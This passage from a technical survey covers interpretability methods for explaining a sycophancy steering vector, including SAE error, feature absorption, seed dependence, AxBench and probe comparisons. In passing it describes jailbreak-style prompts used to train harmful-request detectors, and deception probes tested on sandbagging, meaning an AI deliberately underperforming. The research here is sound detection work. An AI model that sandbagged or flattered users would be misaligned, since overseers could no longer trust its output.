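*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) comes closer to what a researcher with a sycophancy vector would want, because it traces a steering vector's effect through named features. The researchers added vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread", at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B's 62 layers and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model said yes about 39 per cent of the time with a vector and never without one. Researchers can study how the vector changes the answer from "no" to "yes" without deciding whether this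 is introspection, as the title calls it.

The researchers used published transcoders to find the features that pushed hardest towards "no", which they call gates. Many gates are most active without steering and weaken as the steering vector gets stronger. Setting the top 200 gates back to their unsteered strengths reduced the rate of "yes" answers from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Copying their steered strengths into an unsteered run raised the rate from zero to as much as 25.1 per cent. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

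Earlier features, which the researchers call evidence carriers, suppress the gates. Some respond to particular concepts, such as a feature for geological terms when the injected concept is granite. Others, such as features for interjections, are more general. Resetting all the carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled its activity. But no small group of carriers mattered much, and it took about 441,000 of them to reduce the rate of "yes" answers from 38.6 to 13.8 per cent.

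To draw a graph, the researchers score each feature by multiplying two quantities:

feature's contribution = effect of steering on the feature × effect of the feature on the output

Suppose one feature rises by 4 for each unit of steering but changes the output by only 0.1 for each unit it rises, so it contributes 0.4. Another rises by only 1 but changes the output by 2 per unit, so it contributes 2. Ranking the features by how much they rise would put them in the wrong order. Because these rates can change as steering increases, the researchers add up the products from zero to the full steering strength. They also include a term for the SAE's error.

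In the graph for "bread", food-related and more general features feed into the evidence carriers, which lead to the gate at layer 45 that the ablations had already identified. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, although both rely on the same transcoders. The role of attention is less clear. No single head was critical, but the attention layers together helped pass the signal on.

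### What the graphs leave out

Attention is a more general problem for attribution graphs, which hold attention patterns fixed and so don't show why the model attends to some tokens and not others. Ameisen and colleagues use the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active after the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Many sycophancy datasets use the same format, so a graph might trace a sycophantic answer to the option's letter without showing how the model connected that option with the user's opinion.

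OpenMOSS, a research group, has started to address this by extending the replacement model to include interpretable attention units. Neuronpedia now offers these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, and they list the pairs of features that contribute most to one position attending to another.

An ordinary attribution graph also omits inactive features. If a sycophancy vector worked by switching off a feature for correcting the user, that feature would be missing from the graph of the steered run. Comparing that graph with one from an unsteered run could reveal the difference. The steering graph for "bread" similarly includes a gate that the vector suppresses.

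Each graph also describes a single prompt. In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Similarly, a graph of one flattering reply might not apply to the next, so a researcher would have to compare many graphs to find what they share.

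Even on a single prompt, the replacement model may reach the right answer by a different route from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and they differed more in later layers. The graph's predictions are therefore least reliable for long chains of steps, which are also the hardest to trace by other methods.

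Error nodes can stop the tracing because they feed into other nodes but have no incoming connections. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

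## Checking what the features miss or distort

A list of SAE features that explains a steering vector doesn't show what the SAE missed, whereas an attribution graph shows what its transcoders missed as error nodes. If the SAE has no feature for deference, the list will be shorter but look just as complete. The list can also depend on the SAE's width or the random seed used to train it. So the researcher has to check the SAE itself before relying on the feature names, starting with how much of the model's activity it fails to reconstruct.

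### Reconstruction error in units of compute

The basic check is how much of the model's loss the SAE recovers, but the model can become much worse even when this percentage is high. If the loss is normally 2.0, and rises to 2.2 when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations and to 12.0 when zeros replace them, the SAE recovers 98 per cent of the loss. The figure is high mainly because zeros raise the loss so much. But if a similar model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.2, inserting the SAE has undone the equivalent of 90 per cent of the training.

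Something close to this happened with the largest SAE from Gao and colleagues, which reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. Most other SAEs were probably worse. An informal estimate from 2024 put them at 1 to 10 per cent of the original compute, or lower.

Compute is a more informative unit than loss because late improvements take much more compute than early ones. Reducing a model's loss from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, takes far more training than reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5. However, converting loss to compute requires a reliable curve relating the two, which is hard to obtain for most models. A researcher without one can report the raw increase in loss, or use the average activation as the baseline instead of zeros.

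These measures cover ordinary text, so an SAE could score badly because it loses rare technical vocabulary but still preserve everything relevant to flattery, or score well and lose something flattery depends on. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test on the behaviour being studied. If a model normally flatters its users but stops when the researcher inserts the reconstructions, the SAE has lost something the flattery depends on.

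### What the errors contain

Many reconstruction errors are systematic. Random noise would mostly cancel out over a few hundred contrastive pairs, but systematic errors can remain. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents praise and the second deference, and the SAE has no feature for deference. It rebuilds (3, 2) as (3, 0) and (1, 4) as (1, 0), leaving errors of (0, 2) and (0, 4). Each error is the activation with its first entry set to zero, so a linear formula predicts it exactly.

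In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for such formulas in published SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The formulas predicted 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. This suggests that SAEs largely miss whole regions of activation space. Any explanation based on the features would then leave out behaviour that depends on one of these regions.

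Wider SAEs reduce this predictable part of the error. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models when the SAEs got wider but the number of active features stayed the same. Gao and colleagues had seen signs of a similar limit. Their formula for how the error falls with width fitted much better when it included a constant error that remains at any width.

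The nonlinear error may contain fewer undiscovered features than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small. The nonlinear part also affects the model's output, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

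Replacing the SAE's encoder with gradient pursuit reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Predicting the errors from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model worked somewhat better, but explained at most about 10 per cent of the total error.

A researcher can measure how much of a steering vector lies in the errors. Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, so for a difference-in-means vector,

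steering vector = average difference in reconstructions + average difference in errors

In the deference example, if the sycophantic answer in each pair is the more deferential one, the deference doesn't cancel out, and the second term would contain all of it. The researcher can then steer with the second term alone. If that makes the model more sycophantic, the SAE has missed a cause of sycophancy.

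### When a broad feature splits

Even an SAE with small errors can divide the activations unhelpfully. In the simplest case, it splits a broad feature into several narrow ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this with the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. In one Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L", but no single feature for both.

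To detect splits, they train a classifier on the single feature that best identifies a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They score each classifier with F1, which is 1 if the classifier makes no false alarms and misses nothing. If adding another feature raises the score by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of a split.

Splitting does little harm if the researcher notices it, since "lowercase l" and "capital L" are both accurate names. But it can distort a ranking. Suppose a sycophancy vector contains 3 units of deference and 2 of praise. If the SAE has separate features for deferring to doctors, to teachers and to other experts, each might have a strength of 1, and praise would look like the largest component. This is another reason to group similar features before ranking them.

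### The "starts with S" case

Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature still exists but doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues found an example in another Gemma Scope SAE, at layer 3, where feature 6510 appears to represent "starts with S". It has an F1 score of 0.81 as a classifier for such tokens, and the text that activates it looks consistent with that interpretation. But it doesn't activate on the token "short", even though the model can identify the word's first letter as S.

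Feature 1085 is active on that token instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", and its direction also contains a little of the "starts with S" direction, which the researchers had found with a probe. Its cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of that of feature 6510. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

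They used ablation to check that the model relies on the first-letter information in feature 1085. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for a word's first letter and measured how far the correct letter's score exceeded the average score of the other letters. For the word "short", ablating feature 1085 had a much larger effect than ablating any other feature. When they first removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating the rest of it had no significant effect. So a feature that readers would label "short" was also supplying the word's first letter.

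This follows from how SAEs are trained. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and the meaning of "short" is (0, 1), so the activation on "short" is (1, 1). An SAE with these two directions needs both features, each at strength 1. But if training changes the direction for "short" to (0.71, 0.71), the SAE can reconstruct the activation with that feature alone, at a strength of 1.41. The reconstruction is just as accurate, one feature is active instead of two, and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The "starts with S" feature can then stay off for "short" and still activate on every other word that starts with S.

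Absorption requires a hierarchy in which the narrow feature occurs only with the broad one. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one could occur only alongside another, the SAE merged them in the way just described. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, more often in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases where the broad feature is inactive and a single narrow one dominates.

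Sycophancy probably has many such hierarchies. If a feature for deferring to doctors absorbs part of a general deference feature, the general feature won't activate when the user claims to be a doctor. A researcher who ablates the general feature will find that the model still defers to doctors, and may wrongly conclude that deference in general is not involved. To check, the researcher could train a probe for deference, collect the prompts where the probe detects deference but the general feature is inactive, and ablate the features that are active on those prompts.

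### Matryoshka SAEs

The most direct remedy is to change the training so that silencing the broad feature has a cost. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. The SAE has 65,536 features, but its first 2,048 must also rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, as must the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

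loss = |x − x̂₁|² + |x − x̂₂|² + … + |x − x̂₅|²

They also include the usual extra term for dead features.

Suppose there are two groups, with "starts with S" in the first and "short" added in the second. If "starts with S" is inactive on the activation (1, 1), the first group outputs (0, 0), and the squared error is 2. If it is active, the first group outputs (1, 0), and the error is 1. The full SAE can rebuild the activation exactly in both cases, so absorption now raises the total loss from 1 to 2. The first group tends to learn broad features because a few features can rebuild more of the activations if each applies to many tokens.

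Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same first-letter tasks. With an average of 40 active features per token, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50 per cent longer to train, but they were considerably better at isolating an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions. That is closer to what a researcher needs when separating flattery from deference, so the small loss in variance explained seems worth accepting for this purpose.

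The design protects a broad feature only if the narrower ones come in later groups. Two features in the same group can still merge. The training also does not guarantee the same features from one run to the next, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Different seeds, different features

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much the seed matters by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at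 least 0.7 in each case.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared only 42 per cent of them, and two with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared features also had good descriptions. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had almost nothing in common with it and seemed to respond to short groups of characters within longer words. So each SAE misses interpretable features that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude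 that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

This would make an explanation of a steering vector depend on the training run. One seed might produce a feature for praising the user's intelligence, another might produce one for exaggerated enthusiasm, and either could account for the same part of the vector.

A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem is more limited than the low overlap implies. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and only 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the study used a different model and compared only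 the decoder directions.

Removing the unstable features from the reconstructions had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, whereas removing a quarter as many stable features harmed the predictions much more. The unstable features were more often about capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words, and less often about phrases or meanings.

Although the unstable features changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. One can describe any point on a map by its distances north and east, or by its distances north-east and south-east. Similarly, two SAEs may learn different directions within the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a direction learned for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter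 of runs. The experiment does not prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has the same cause.

The unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens, so more training did not remove the problem. The original ReLU design had almost no unstable features, but it explained only 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at about the same sparsity. A better remedy was to pool the features of several SAEs, remove duplicates, keep the features most likely to reappear and briefly train the resulting SAE. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained about as much variance.

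A researcher with less computing power can decompose the steering vector with two or three SAEs trained from different seeds and rely mainly on the features they share. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Features from an untrained network

Agreement between seeds is more informative than a good description. Bricken and colleagues had already found easily described features in a small model with shuffled weights, and the same problem occurs in much larger networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers. They then had a language model describe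 100 features from each SAE and use the descriptions to predict which tokens activated them.

In the larger models, the scores for the trained and random networks were very similar. But the scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model new random numbers for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

A likely explanation is that text already contains structure that an SAE can find. A random network always converts the word "Tuesday" into the same vector, and some trace of that vector survives through the layers. The SAE can learn a feature for that trace, and the feature is easy to describe correctly as "the word Tuesday". Heap and colleagues found that the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if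 those layers represented more abstract concepts.

So a high average score for descriptions is not evidence that the SAE has found something the model learned. But features from trained models may still be meaningful, because an SAE can find simple features in a random network and abstract ones in a trained network, and the descriptions of both can be accurate. Other tests do distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, most of the stability between seeds disappeared, although many descriptions still scored well. Steering tests also help, because a random network has no sycophantic behaviour for a feature to change.

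An explanation of a steering vector may describe only the wording of the dataset. If the sycophantic answers often contain "brilliant", a feature for that word will probably differ between the two sides of each pair, even in a random network. To check for this, a researcher could encode the same pairs with an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model. Any feature with an equivalent in that SAE may reflect the text alone, so it needs a steering test before it can count as part of the explanation.

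### Do larger SAEs keep the same features?

Splitting and seed dependence have led many researchers to doubt that there is a correct list of features to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there could be one. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list, and prove that an SAE that is too small to learn the whole list will still learn the most common ones. Under their assumptions, an SAE with m features recovers an atom if

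p ≥ C × T(m)

where p is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all the atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant. A wider SAE leaves fewer atoms outside, so T(m) falls and rarer atoms qualify. The ones that qualified before still do, which means that larger SAEs should keep many of the features of smaller ones.

The test used SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in each of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis.

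The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost to splitting should come back in a large enough SAE. The feature for text beginning with "a" did so. The table gives the share of inputs with each beginning that activated it:

| Features in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 features had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", each of which also contained some of the direction for "a". Peng and colleagues call such mixtures molecules. The largest SAE had the three narrow features and a broad one for "a". The dip in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs more active features per input, so too much sparsity was probably part of the cause. This could also explain why Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs, since the ones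 they tested may have been in the middle of the range or too sparse for their width.

The results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that the features shared by all their SAEs tended to be the ones active most often. As an SAE gets wider, the number of shared features can grow while they make up a smaller fraction of the total. The guarantee is also fairly weak, since it may cover only a small fraction of a large SAE's features.

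The main limitation is that both models tested were embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. A steering vector acts on the residual stream of a model that writes text, where later layers use the activation. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. If the theory holds there, whether an SAE has a feature for deference will depend on how common deference is in its training text. A researcher studying sycophancy could then add sycophantic conversations to that text to make the missing feature more likely to appear, which may take less compute than training a much wider SAE.

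## Choosing between features, probes and plain steering vectors

A researcher who already knows which behaviour to study, and can collect examples of it, may not need an SAE. A few hundred contrastive pairs are enough to train a probe that detects sycophancy or to compute a vector that changes it. Training an SAE takes far more data. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of steering methods, describes the results of steering with SAE features as mixed. Even when a published SAE is available, its features are only worth using if they do something that a probe or vector made from the pairs cannot.

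Since 2025, direct comparisons have mostly favoured simpler methods over sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These comparisons measure how well a method detects or changes a behaviour, whereas an SAE is meant to explain one, so an SAE could perform worse and still be useful. But some of the reasons SAEs perform worse also make their explanations less reliable.

### AxBench

The best-known comparison is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). *AXBENCH* covers two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope features. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that included each concept, and the model under study wrote 72 ordinary replies. Most methods could learn from these 144 examples.

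The detection test used about 72 new examples per concept. Some were deliberately difficult because they used a related word in a different sense. For example, a text about a financial bank might test a method's ability to detect the concept of riverbanks. The metric, AUROC, is the probability that a method scores a random example of the concept higher than a random example without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

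For the steering test, the model answered ten everyday instructions per concept while each method tried to work the concept into the reply. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the result. They combined the three ratings that a language model gave each reply, from 0 to 2, with a harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

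A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. Jørgensen and Hansen later used the same scoring in experiments. When steered with a feature for alcohol, Gemma-2-9B translated "good evening" into French correctly and then warned against excessive drinking. This response scored 1.5. When steered with a feature for China, the model recommended sights in Beijing to someone who had asked about Montgomery, Alabama, and the response scored 0.

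The average scores in AxBench across the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

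LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer towards it.

Prompting was by far the best steering method. Difference in means and SAE features both steered poorly, though difference in means beat SAE features on about 59 per cent of concepts, only a small advantage (a tie counts as half a win). The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering, much as in *Representation Engineering*.

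The two SAE rows show that the labels caused much of the problem with detection. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to pick the best feature, instead of picking by label, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE usually had a feature that could detect the concept, but it was often not the one labeled with that concept. Steering did not improve, which fits Arad and colleagues' finding that few features are good at both detection and steering.

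The detection scores also look more impressive than they are. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, nearly as well as the best methods, so most of the concepts must have been easy to recognise from vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor performance at least partly to the SAEs' labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The concepts used in the comparison came from these same labels, which might seem to favour SAEs. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base model.

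The fine-tuning baseline may also have been weaker than it had to be. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a steering score of 0.914 for LoRA in Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original study, although the two studies may have trained LoRA differently.

AxBench tests whether an SAE's feature labels can be trusted, but not whether the SAE can explain a steering vector. However well a prompt makes a model flatter its users, it doesn't show what a sycophancy vector contains. The labels still matter for explanation, because if a feature labelled "praise" neither detects praise nor produces it, finding that feature in a sycophancy vector explains very little.

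### Choosing the features with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal in May 2026. They argued that SAEs had done badly on AxBench because of how their features were selected and labelled, so they replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given posts on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

Suppose a feature is active on 30 per cent of the tokens in one post and 2 per cent in another. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the feature predicts that the first post has a tag such as "baseball" and the second does not. Jørgensen and Hansen compared these predictions with the real tags for every pair of feature and tag, using a version of the F1 score that adjusts for how common each tag is. They discarded tags with too few posts and features with very low output scores, Arad and colleagues' measure of how much a feature affects the next token. Then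 they kept the 50 best matches from each site.

On several of the 11 sites, the selected features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where LoRA scored around 0.6. They were still worse than prompting overall, but the gap mostly disappeared on the concept rating alone. The features put the right concept into the text but made it somewhat less fluent or less responsive to the question. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and don't expect it to be very useful in products.

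The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs. It compares the 50 best matches from each site with LoRA's average over AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the original labels, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might well have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with the Llama Scope SAEs.

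Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature and present this as a difference from AxBench. But Wu and colleagues write that they did the same for each concept, so this probably does not explain the improvement. Better selection explains at least some of it. The features that the procedure selected steered better than randomly chosen ones even when Jørgensen and Hansen used the original Neuronpedia labels for both.

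The labelled data were easy to get in this case because Stack Exchange users had already tagged the posts. For most sites, the whole experiment took less than a day on a single server. Nobody has tagged millions of conversations for deference or flattery, so a researcher would have to label at least some, and could use the same labels to compute a difference in means directly. For a known behaviour, then, the method no longer has the advantage of needing no labels, but it still has the smaller advantage that a single dataset with many tags can label many features at once.

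*Qwen-Scope* describes two main ways of finding features to steer with. Only one, searching automatic descriptions, avoids collecting examples, and it did badly in AxBench. Researchers still often compare contrasting examples instead. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) summarises two SAE methods as baselines, and both use such comparisons.

### Mathematics and formatting

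SAE features did better than an ordinary steering vector in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model* (Xie, 2025). Xie tried to get Gemma-2 base models to solve word problems step by step. He computed the ordinary steering vector by subtracting the activations on plain questions from those on questions preceded by eight worked examples. For the SAE, he listed the most active features at the end of each kind of prompt, removed those on both lists, and steered with one of the rest.

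Adding the feature at a constant strength made the model repeat one word, as in "Since Since Since". Xie therefore started with a high strength and reduced it over the first eight or nine tokens. The table shows how often the last number in the reply was correct on two sets of word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP:

| | GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B | SVAMP, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.3% | 64.7% |
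| Activation difference | 12.1% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| One SAE feature | 16.8% | 49.1% | 68.6% |
| One added word | 16.4% | 48.7% | 67.5% |
| Eight worked examples | 27.2% | 69.6% | 80.6% |

Across four sets of problems and two models, steering with the SAE feature beat steering with the activation difference in every comparison except GSM8K in the larger model. Worked examples beat every form of steering. Adding one word to the prompt ("Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one) worked almost as well as the feature, so the feature may do little more than start the answer with a useful word. If so, calling it a reasoning feature would be misleading.

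The activation difference and the SAE feature performed equally well on only some instruction-following tasks, although Xie concludes that the two methods were equally good at following instructions. They were about equal at making the chat version of Gemma-2-9B answer in a particular language. The activation difference produced valid JSON 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 43.9 per cent for the best SAE feature, and was slightly better at writing in lower case (95.6 against 92.2 per cent). The SAE feature was better at writing in upper case (81.6 against 65.5 per cent).

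Neuronpedia's label for that upper-case feature is about rules and conditions in user agreements, so nobody searching the labels for "upper case" would have found it. Perhaps the feature works because these agreements often contain passages in capitals.

### Detecting harmful intent

AxBench trained and tested its detectors on similar text, but in practice a detector also has to work on text unlike its training examples. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team that had built Gemma Scope, reported a test of this with detectors of harmful user requests.

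The researchers expected probes that use SAE features to generalize better than ordinary probes. An ordinary probe can put weight on every entry of an activation, so it can pick up many accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features would have to rely on the most important concepts, such as violence or danger, which should still apply to new kinds of prompt.

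The training set had 4,046 prompts. In some, a harmful request came with a jailbreak, such as an instruction to play a character. In others, harmful text appeared inside a harmless request, such as a request to count the words in that text. A second set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not in the training set. All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B.

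The ordinary linear probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

In another test, Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, so it could use everything the SAE had kept, not just a few features. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on the new ones. The SAE had therefore discarded some of the information that helped the original probe generalise, and an explanation based on the SAE's features would miss that information too.

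The features did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the ordinary probe's score also benefited from the SAE. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could identify such accidental cues about as well.

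The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but keep them as a tool. It based the decision on this experiment and on poor results from other groups, including AxBench and attempts to remove knowledge from models. It also suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, who co-wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that the experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable parts might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A fairer test would let people read the features and choose which ones the classifier may use, as he and his colleagues had done when they removed gender from the classifier that distinguished professors from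 nurses.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs can't. A slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but the size of the gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE could then represent the model's concept correctly and still lose to a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse. This would also suit the study of sycophancy, where the aim is to explain what makes the model agree, whatever people would call it.

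Marks's objection applies to the probes with a few features but not to the probe on the whole reconstruction, which had no limit on the number of features and still did worse. But the kind of test he preferred has some support. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios. It scored only 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. They then had a language model describe 100 directions in the activations and judge which would apply beyond role-playing. A probe restricted to the 19 it rated highest scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging.

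So inspecting directions before choosing which to use can help a detector generalise. But Yoo and Skapars used principal components, which require much less computation than SAE features, and did not test whether SAE features would work better.

Ordinary probes do not always generalise as well as they did for DeepMind. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests in four model families. The probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 per cent of a set of benign prompts that sound harmful. They were trained on only 450 prompts, about a ninth as many as DeepMind's, which may explain some of the difference. A score of 0.999 therefore applies only to the probe and test set that produced it.

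Probes and SAEs may both fail on combinations of features that were missing from their training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a small example with three features, in which the training data contains features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. When features 1 and 3 appeared together, even an SAE trained with the correct answers failed to recover them. Sparse coding, which searches for a short list of features separately for each activation, succeeded. If this also happens in language models, a detector trained on flattery and deference only in separate examples might fail on a reply that contains both.

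### DeepMind's change of approach

In December 2025 the DeepMind team said it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. It now starts from a problem that matters for safety and chooses a measurable task to stand in for it. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and turns to more complicated ones only when these fail.

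The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations at a given sparsity, because it had no way to turn a smaller error into a more useful SAE. It had learned more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent. It still thought that SAEs were powerful for finding things nobody was looking for, but that researchers with a clear target would do better to build a dataset for it.

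Some readers objected that major discoveries often come from curiosity, and that this approach would discourage curiosity-driven work. The team accepted that this might be true and said its own members disagreed about the balance between the two. Meanwhile, a group at Google added probes to deployed versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

For someone studying sycophancy, the choice depends on the purpose:

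| Purpose | Start with | What SAE features can add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known behaviour | A linear probe or difference in means, tested on unfamiliar prompts | A way to spot misleading cues in the training examples |
| Steer a known behaviour | Prompting, then fine-tuning or a steering vector | Occasionally a better direction, if labelled examples are available to choose it |
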